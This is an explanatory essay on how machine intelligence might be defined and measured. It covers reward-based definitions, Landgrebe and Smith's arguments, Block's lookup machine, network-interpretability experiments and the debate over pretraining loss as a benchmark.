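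- If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- If one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one.

If the preferences satisfy these axioms, each history has a numerical utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility that it brings:

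reward for a step = utility of the history with the step − utility of the history without it

If a fly's day is worth 0 at dawn, 0.3 once it has fed and 0.8 once it has also mated, then the rewards are 0.3 for feeding and 0.5 for mating, which add up to the value of the day. Legg and Hutter do not allow negative rewards, so a setback can't subtract from the total, but an environment can still account for setbacks by giving the whole reward at the end of the day. State-based rewards need a fifth axiom, which restricts how an earlier step can affect the agent's preferences about what follows.

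A sum of rewards can therefore describe what is good for a fruit fly unless the fly's preferences break one of the four axioms. An animal would break the last axiom if it valued survival above any amount of food, so that it always preferred staying safe and hungry to any gamble that risked death. But such an animal would never leave its nest to feed. Landgrebe and Smith do not identify an axiom that the fruit fly breaks. The fly's erratic rewards are not a problem either, because the formula allows rewards to be random.

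### A better version of the objection

The comparison with ants and termites is evidence about machines and does not count against the formula. A neural network that fails in a house earns little reward there, so the formula correctly gives it a lower score. To show that the formula is too weak, the critics need an example of an agent that scores highly but cannot do what an ant does.

Such an agent is possible because a house or a garden would take a very long program to describe, and so gets almost no weight in the formula. If the shortest program for a garden were 1,000 bits long, perfect success in a million such gardens would add less than 10⁻²⁹⁵ to an agent's score. An agent that did well in simple environments but was helpless in every garden could easily outscore an ant.

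Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do reasonably well in many complex environments. This is plausible, because an agent that can learn in one environment can often learn in another, but the formula doesn't guarantee that these environments include gardens. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that a high score doesn't ensure an insect's ability to cope with nature, though the formula's weights are a better reason to think so than the reasons they give.

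### Brooks's standard

Landgrebe and Smith prefer a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In 1991 he described his goal of building robots that could move around in changing environments and sense their surroundings well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". Landgrebe and Smith turn this goal into a definition of basic intelligence that applies directly to natural environments and avoids the difficulty of defining human intelligence. They add that a machine as intelligent as an ant would already be very useful if people could set its goals.

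But Brooks's standard also defines intelligence by success. By that standard, an animal's senses are good enough if they let it live and reproduce, which is close to biological fitness. Like the reward formula, the standard doesn't describe how perception works. One could write it as a set of Legg–Hutter environments that give an agent a reward of 1 if it survives and reproduces. The main disagreement is about which environments matter. Brooks cares about natural, changing ones, which have almost no weight in the formula.

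Brooks's standard improves on fitness alone because it excludes grasses, which do not move around. But it still admits the many bacteria that swim towards food and reproduce by dividing. It also excludes most worker ants, because they never reproduce, even though ants are Landgrebe and Smith's own example of basic intelligence. Requiring only that some members of the colony or species reproduce would include these ants, but it would still admit the bacteria.

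The environment may not have to be physical. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposes real software environments such as operating systems and databases. A database that thousands of people are editing also changes in ways an agent inside it cannot control.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that if machines cannot reach the intelligence of an ant, they cannot reach that of a mammal or a person either. This assumes that human intelligence includes the kind an ant has. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, gives a reason to doubt that. He accepts that a creature with senses tuned to its tasks can cope with fairly sophisticated environments without concepts, but he thinks there is a limit to what it can do without them. If insects manage without concepts, a machine might be good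 with concepts and still be unable to do what an insect does.

### Why they think no machine can meet it

The claim that machines cannot meet even Brooks's standard depends on a distinction between logic systems and complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines, cars and neural networks as logic systems. The same variables always describe a logic system, its behaviour has stable long-run statistics, and it works much the same way wherever it is.

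Complex systems, such as animals, the weather and human conversations, have none of these properties. When a child learns to swim, her behaviour can vary in new ways. Children in a playground form patterns that can change at any moment, for many reasons. A housefly that manages well outdoors becomes erratic behind a window pane.

An agent in the real world constantly has to deal with complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers need a mathematical model to build such an agent, and that they can either write the model themselves or have a program learn it from data. Writing it requires a fixed list of variables, which a complex system does not have. Learning it requires representative data, which a process without stable statistics cannot supply, because even a very long record of the past may be a poor sample of the future. For the same reason, they argue, nobody can set up suitable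 rewards for training. They imagine a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball.

New kinds of events are a problem for machine learning, but they do not always require new variables. A camera made before drones existed can film one with the same pixels it uses to film a bird. The difficulty is knowing what to do about the drone, which is a matter of degree.

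The argument also doesn't affect the Legg–Hutter definition, because an environment can be part of the sum if it has a computable description, even if no engineer could find that description.

Perhaps engineers could do without a model by letting intelligence evolve. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can produce AI before long, and will do so unless something prevents it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that evolution produced intelligence but deny that we could do the same. Evolution worked without a plan, through an immense series of mostly chance events and through the drive to survive and reproduce, which they believe every organism has. They argue that we do not know how to build that drive, or how to recreate evolutionary pressure outside artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They add that evolution is more complex than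 the intelligence it produced, so it would be easier to emulate intelligence directly.

This is more than evolution needs. Natural selection requires inherited differences that affect how many offspring an organism leaves, and grass can have those without a drive to do anything. People can also use a process they can't model. They bred sheepdogs from wolves long before anyone had a theory of heredity. But Landgrebe and Smith are right that Chalmers's second step does not follow from his first. The fact that evolution once produced intelligence doesn't show that people can repeat the process soon, or with the computers they have.

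### Do machines need perfect models?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith later developed their argument. He asks what they mean by saying that mathematics "cannot" model complex systems. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof, and Rapaport argues that they show, at most, that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully with present methods.

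They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He compares the argument to saying that we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

Rapaport also doubts that an intelligent machine needs a full model. People drive with incomplete knowledge and make mistakes, so he would judge self-driving cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. A model often works better when it leaves things out. Tracking every atom of gas in the balloon would only distract a balloonist. But he thinks language models lack real understanding, and he expects AI to need other methods as well.

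Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, poses a dilemma for the critics about what it means to cope with a complex system. Computer models of hurricanes are imperfect, but they are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. If using them counts as coping, machines can cope with imperfect models too. If it does not, people cannot cope with hurricanes either, and failing to cope does not show a lack of human-level intelligence.

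Machines can manage without predicting their surroundings. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, and its designer doesn't need to understand the weather either, only the heater. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope in some way that does not depend on models, while machines have only models. But it is odd to start from Brooks's standard and then insist that a machine can meet it only with a mathematical model of the world, since he called his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation".

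The book relies more on a different argument, that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to emulate the human brain, which is itself a complex system. Simon replies that copying a particular thing is different from making another thing of the same type. A simulated hurricane can behave like a real one without predicting where a particular hurricane will land. Similarly, someone who wanted to upload their own mind might need an exact copy of their brain, but a machine could have human-level intelligence without copying any particular person's brain.

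Simon also questions whether digital systems have to be simple. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours, and the results can be very complex. A neural network's settings change throughout training, and training can get stuck in one region of possible settings. Some machines may therefore be complex systems themselves. He leaves open whether good enough approximations exist for every complex system, though he thinks recent space missions give some reason for optimism.

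### Conversation, bookings and San Francisco

The 2021 paper also makes claims about particular tasks, and later results have weakened them. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines could not learn to hold real conversations, and that nobody could build one that responds spontaneously over a longer period, as people do. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

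People now have conversations much longer than five minutes with language models every day. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted, more cautiously, that a trained model would fail in some conversation before long, and in a way that no person would. Language models still do this, for example when they cite nonexistent books as if they were real. But one strange failure in a million conversations would make this prediction true, so we learn little from it about how well machines can converse.

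According to Landgrebe and Smith, chatbots in 2021 still could not smoothly book a room or a flight without extra effort from the customer. They were describing the technology at the time and did not claim that it could never improve. In January 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could make bookings by operating a web browser, although it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Some of the remaining effort is for security, since few people would want a program to spend their money without asking.

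Driving is the clearest case, because they chose the example themselves. They argued that traffic in downtown San Francisco was too changeable for anyone to collect adequate training data or define adequate rewards. Waymo's driverless cars have carried paying passengers through San Francisco since 2023.

Rare combinations of events are a real danger for driverless cars, as Landgrebe and Smith warned. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from another company, Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. But Landgrebe and Smith had argued that such events would make adequate training impossible, and years of driverless taxi service are strong evidence against that. Success in a carefully mapped city does not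 show that the cars could handle their other example, the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which still has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. The new edition applies the argument to large language models, and it adds a chapter on the limits of physics and a discussion of practical intelligence, or knowing how to do something as opposed to knowing facts about it. A language model that can explain how to ride a bicycle but cannot ride one would illustrate the difference. A driverless taxi is a harder case for them, since driving is a practical skill.

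Read literally, Brooks's standard still excludes every driverless taxi, because taxis do not maintain life or reproduce. This makes the impossibility claim easier to defend but much less interesting, since few people who ask whether a machine is intelligent want to know whether it can reproduce.

The taxis do not prove the reward-based definition right either. They show that engineers can build a machine that succeeds at a difficult task in an open environment, but they do not settle whether intelligence consists in success. The Legg–Hutter formula would also give a driverless taxi a very low score, as it does Deep Blue, because each can do only one thing.

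## Can a system do well on its objective without being intelligent?

If intelligence consists in success, then anything that succeeds completely is intelligent, however it does so. The philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that a system can succeed completely without being intelligent. He was arguing against a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under that definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, so only the replies count.

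### The lookup machine

Suppose the two sides of an hour-long conversation take turns typing one sentence each. English has a limited number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they imitate a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

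When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. Every reply is sensible because the programmers checked it in advance, but Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

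If the objective gave a point for each sensible reply, this machine would get every point. A person would probably lose a few by misreading a question or getting bored. Block rejects the premise that the capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence. He accepts that we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, but he thinks this evidence can mislead us.

Block doesn't require an intelligent being to think as humans do. If we met Martians who wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He rules out one way of producing replies without saying which ways qualify. He admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks, but he doesn't need a rival theory to give a counterexample, just as we could reject a definition of life that included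 paper clips without knowing exactly what life is.

Block argues that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, what it did with them would be its own achievement. This is his reply to the objection that the programmers' intelligence lies behind every intelligent machine. But when the lookup machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He adds that even without programmers to copy, an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because all it does is match strings of text.

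A defender could say that the machine isn't really answering anyone, since its replies existed before the judge asked anything. That may be right, but a score for sensible replies doesn't measure where the replies came from.

### A memorising agent

Scoring an agent across many environments does not rule out a machine that only looks up memorised moves. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that agents a computer could run can come as close as we like to the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure. Such an agent can use a finite table of what AIXI, the top-scoring agent, would do after every possible history in the first k steps. When the table runs out, the agent repeats one arbitrary action forever. No computer can run AIXI, but some program contains the right table, even if nobody knows how to find it.

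The proof works because rewards in the distant future add very little to the score. For the first k steps, the memorising agent does what AIXI would do in every environment, so it expects the same rewards. It can lose only what AIXI would have earned later. The thesis uses discounting, and with a constant discount factor γ, the share of the maximum score that remains after k steps is γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, then

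share remaining after 44 steps = 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097

An agent that follows a table of 44 steps gets within 1 percent of the maximum of AIXI's score, even though it does nothing sensible from the 45th step on.

The argument also works for Legg and Hutter's own version, which caps the total reward instead of discounting. AIXI's score is then a finite sum of non-negative rewards, so the part it earns after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows. A short table may earn nothing in an environment that gives no reward for the first million steps, but if the table is long enough, the rewards that come after it ends make up only a tiny part of AIXI's score. Without a discount factor, there is no simple formula for how long the table has to be.

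The memorising agent is also harder to dismiss than a specialist like Deep Blue. Its table covers every environment, including those in which AIXI would explore first and then change its behaviour based on what it found, so the agent appears to learn for k steps.

### How big would the table be?

Block considers the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

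(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller machine would store a single reply to each remark, but it would still need 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations to cover every possible sequence of the judge's 50 sentences. At the same pace, the judge would make about four remarks in five minutes, which would require 10⁶⁰ stored conversations, more than there are atoms in the Earth. Each further remark makes the table 10¹⁵ times larger.

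The memorising agent's table can be much smaller if the agent has two possible actions and every environment sends one of two signals at each step. The 44-step table then has about 35 trillion one-bit entries, or 4.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. With ten possible signals, it would need about 10⁴⁴ entries. If γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the table would have to cover 459 steps to get equally close to the maximum, and even with two signals it would need more than 10¹³⁸ entries.

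The objection from size is therefore correct that nobody could build the lookup machine for realistic conversations. Block replies that the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that could exist only in principle is enough to refute it. He also suggests that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

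The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to amend the definition to require that an intelligent system give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the definition now depends on how a system produces its replies. The amendment is also ambiguous. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because our brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine may qualify too.

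A better defence uses Carnap's idea of explication. An engineer might accept a definition as a useful replacement for the everyday concept if it gives the wrong answer only about machines that nobody can build. Block considers a similar proposal and replies that nobody had given any reason to expect it to be fruitful. Even if it is, the size of the table supports using good conversation as a measure of intelligence, not as a definition of it. A complete table would be too large to build, so a real system that talks well for an hour must be using some shorter method, but that method may still be a bad one.

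### The same skull, drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures with no overall target. Users chose the ones they liked from 15 pictures at a time, and the program produced altered versions of the networks behind them. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the first in a standard layered form, replaced its connection strengths with random ones and trained it to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its loss, for 100,000 rounds on all 65,536 pixels, and the resulting skull looked the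 same as the original.

Each neuron in the networks also responds to every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the face remain unrelated through all 12 inner layers and match only in the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in different places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

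Changing one connection in the bred network opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, such changes only distort the picture. The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One connection in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side without changing the rest of the apple.

The networks mix several unusual types of neuron, but networks with only a standard type were also disorganised after training. To check whether the trained network was orderly in a way that single neurons wouldn't show, Kumar and colleagues combined the neurons' activity in other ways, and also changed groups of connections in random directions. The bred skull image still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its structure.

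Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy problem and do not claim that gradient descent always has this result. In an earlier experiment, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when its only objective was to match a given picture. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method. More varied data might also help. The language model GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese in all three trials. GPT-4 got both sums right, though Kumar and colleagues do not know whether it had learned a single method of adding or just more special cases.

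Neither skull network is intelligent, so the experiment isn't a direct counterexample to the loss-based definition. It shows that a loss can be almost zero without determining how a network is organised. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two networks can agree on everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the trained network only had to copy one picture, and being able to alter that picture wouldn't have lowered its loss. Picbreeder's users may have preferred symmetrical pictures, in which case some of the bred network's good organisation came from that preference.

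### Predicting orbits without gravity

The second experiment involved a much larger network and a task that people consider a great scientific achievement. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

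F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn this law (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star, about 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters.

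The network predicted orbits very accurately in solar systems outside its training data. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed in place.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict forces instead of positions. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's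 law all five times.

This comparison favours the simple method, because a light planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system, so that only the distance was left to vary. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did not recover the law either.

They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. But when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. This makes sense given the objective, since a network that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

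The method is limited because researchers have to specify a theory to test. Vafa and colleagues can show that the network does not extrapolate in line with Newton's theory, but not what it uses instead. They also gave the force problem to three language models from 2025, whose predictions were mostly poor. This is weak evidence about current models, because the researchers tested only five solar systems and did not tell the models that the numbers were forces.

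### Was the network or the set-up to blame?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from how Vafa's team presented the problem. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal map of positions was still inaccurate, with an R² of about 0.86. A network needs to know how far apart two bodies are to work out the force between them.

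They therefore trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding some noise so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. The result depended on how many past positions a network could use. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. We can see why. If a planet kept moving in a straight line at a constant speed, its next position would be

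next = 2 × current − previous

Gravity pulls the planet off the straight line through its last two positions, so a network given only those positions has to work out gravity's pull to predict the next one. A network given 100 past positions could instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. That network's R² was about 0.998 for the measurements of the ellipse, but only about 0.9 for the force.

The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions than the force-based one, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between them by loss would therefore pick Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for understanding the world but not sufficient. They speculate that the force-based method would cope better with situations unlike those in training.

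Liu and colleagues go too far when they describe fitting ellipses as effectively memorising the training data. Kepler's ellipses were a great discovery, and they apply to planets he never saw. The experiment shows that low loss doesn't guarantee Newton's kind of understanding, but a network with low loss may still understand something. The experiment was also simpler than the original one, with one time interval and the same strength of gravity around every star. Liu and colleagues found the force inside the network only because they knew what to look for.

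*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network to test it can corrupt the physics it has already learned. The extra training may therefore have caused some of the bad force predictions. But it can't explain the inaccurate map of positions, which Liu and colleagues found without further training.

### Testing on unseen data

A defender of the loss-based definition can require low loss on data that the system did not see in training, which researchers routinely hold back for this purpose. This improves the definition, because a system that has only stored its training examples can have zero training loss. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 10 × 10 may get every question in it right, but the table doesn't contain 37 × 46. To answer that correctly, the child must know something that applies to both old and new questions.

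Held-out data also rules out any lookup machine that people could build. If a machine stored a trillion of the 10⁷⁵⁰ possible conversations and the judge chose remarks at random, the chance that it had stored the conversation that took place would be about 1 in 10⁷³⁸. Real judges are more predictable, but not nearly enough for the machine to succeed.

The complete lookup machine would still pass a test on unseen data, because its table already covers every conversation the test could include. The definition Block argued against already required sensible replies to anything the judge might say. Testing on unseen data estimates how well a system would do on all the inputs we haven't tried, and the complete table does well on those too. In the skull experiment, the training data included every pixel, so none were left for testing.

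Tests on unseen data are also limited because the data usually comes from the same source as the training data. Vafa and colleagues tested their network on new solar systems, but these came from the same simulator as the training data, and the task was the same. The network's weakness appeared only when the task changed. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five types of network on eight kinds of physical system, under 25 sets of conditions, and found that performance depended heavily on the conditions. Larger networks and more complex training data sometimes helped, but did not reliably improve performance under unfamiliar conditions.

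A low loss on unseen data also doesn't show how much training a system needed, which is one reason François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence.

The defender can answer most of this by adding more tests. Predicting forces is also a task with a loss, and the orbit network did badly at it, so it did not succeed at everything. If the bred skull network is better organised than the trained one, it should learn to draw a winking skull sooner, which researchers could measure. Vafa and colleagues found some evidence of such a link in Othello, where networks that did better on their test of internal structure also tended to learn new tasks about the board more easily.

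This is a good reply to both experiments, because poor internal structure matters mainly when it leads to failure at something else. But accepting it means giving up the idea that low loss on the training objective is enough, and someone has to decide which other tasks count. It also doesn't help with the memorising agent, whose table already covers the first k steps of every environment anyone could add.

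## Does a language model's prediction loss measure its intelligence?

The skull and orbit networks each learned one narrow task. A large language model learns to predict a vast range of human writing and computer code, so its loss is a more plausible measure of intelligence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this loss as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He also wants them to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models.

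### Perplexity and compression

Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity, the average loss per token:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones. Perplexity itself is e raised to this power:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts a token. If the model always splits its probability equally among four tokens, including the correct one, the correct token gets a probability of 0.25 each time, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. In real text, some tokens are much harder to predict than others. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 three times and 0.05 once has a log-perplexity of 0.83 and a perplexity of 2.3, and the one poorly predicted token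 accounts for 90 percent of the loss.

Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent. To compress a text, one gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. Suppose the next word is "the" with probability 1/2, "a" with probability 1/4, and "my" or "your" with probability 1/8 each. Suitable codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends. Each code's length in bits is

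length = −log₂ p

which is the loss on that word, measured in bits. Most probabilities don't give whole numbers of bits, but a method called arithmetic coding encodes the whole text at once and wastes no more than about two bits in total. A model with a lower loss therefore produces a smaller file, provided that whoever opens the file has the same model. It also works in reverse, because any code implies a prediction. A compressor that uses a three-bit code for "my" is in effect giving it a probability of 1/8.

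Compression seems relevant to intelligence because it requires finding regularities. A list of the first million square numbers fills several megabytes, but anyone who recognises the pattern can replace it with one short sentence.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki lists what OpenAI's models could do as their loss fell. The essay doesn't state the logarithm's base, so the effective choices and bits below assume natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning.

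| Model | Log-perplexity | Effective choices per token | Bits per token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1.31 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 | Resolving open mathematics problems |

With logarithms to base 2, the effective choices would be 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So even if a lower loss reliably brings new abilities, we can't use the loss to predict which ones.

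Going from 2.5 effective choices to 2.1 could separate a chatbot from a system that does original mathematics, because small differences add up over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token piece of code about e^(100 × 0.15), or 3.3 million, times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

The average loss also doesn't show where the predictions improved. Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict. The whole fall of 0.15 could come from one token in 26, if the probability the model gives the correct token there rose from 1 percent to 50 percent. The loss would fall by the same amount if those tokens determined whether the program works or if they were odd spellings in one programmer's comments.

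Some of the loss can never be eliminated. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason, and no amount of intelligence would make that choice predictable. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how high this minimum loss, or floor, is. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3. He expects small reductions in loss near the floor to correspond to larger increases in intelligence.

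Equal falls in loss may not be equal gains in intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects more generally that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. Loss might still rank models by intelligence without measuring how far apart they are. The Mohs scale ranks minerals this way, by which can scratch which, although the difference in hardness between corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 is far larger than the steps below it.

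### Which text, and which tokens?

Even the ranking of models by prediction loss depends on which text they predict. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Pachocki notes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. A company could also improve its model's score on code by training it on more code, even if the model learned nothing else. Someone has to choose the test text, just as someone using the Legg–Hutter measure has to choose how much each environment counts.

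Average loss per token is also hard to compare between different companies' models, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, so each has a total loss of 240. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 240, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0, even though they predicted the passage equally well.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, supports Pachocki's initiative in a statement quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi. Suleyman reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead, which would be about 0.35 for both models. The log-perplexity comparison is fair because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and the two models share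 a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. But most companies cannot see one another's test data.

### Similar loss, different abilities

Pachocki's figures use a model's loss after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving a problem or writing code that works. Pachocki concedes that his measure doesn't count progress outside pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. If a text contains "68 × 47 = 3,196", the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the answer straight away, not on whether it could reach the answer by writing out the multiplication first.

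Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

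| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, so a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

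Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason step by step. Capabilities kept improving in those years, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and turned to reinforcement learning instead.

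The flat stretch could be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 per new token would equal about 0.86 per old token, and the graph would not show this improvement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's results make an artefact less likely to explain the whole pattern, because Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses on Anthropic's own data but their capability scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

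Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and later methods such as reinforcement learning as ways to elicit abilities the model already has. He could therefore reply that GPT-4.5 may be more intelligent than o3 but have had less help in using its intelligence. This may be true, but it makes the measure difficult to test, since one could explain any failure by a low-loss model as poor elicitation. It also departs from ordinary use, because working through a hard problem step by step is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, and o3 does this better than GPT-4.5.

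Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model that predicts very well will usually be quite capable, but one that predicts less well may have become just as capable in another way.

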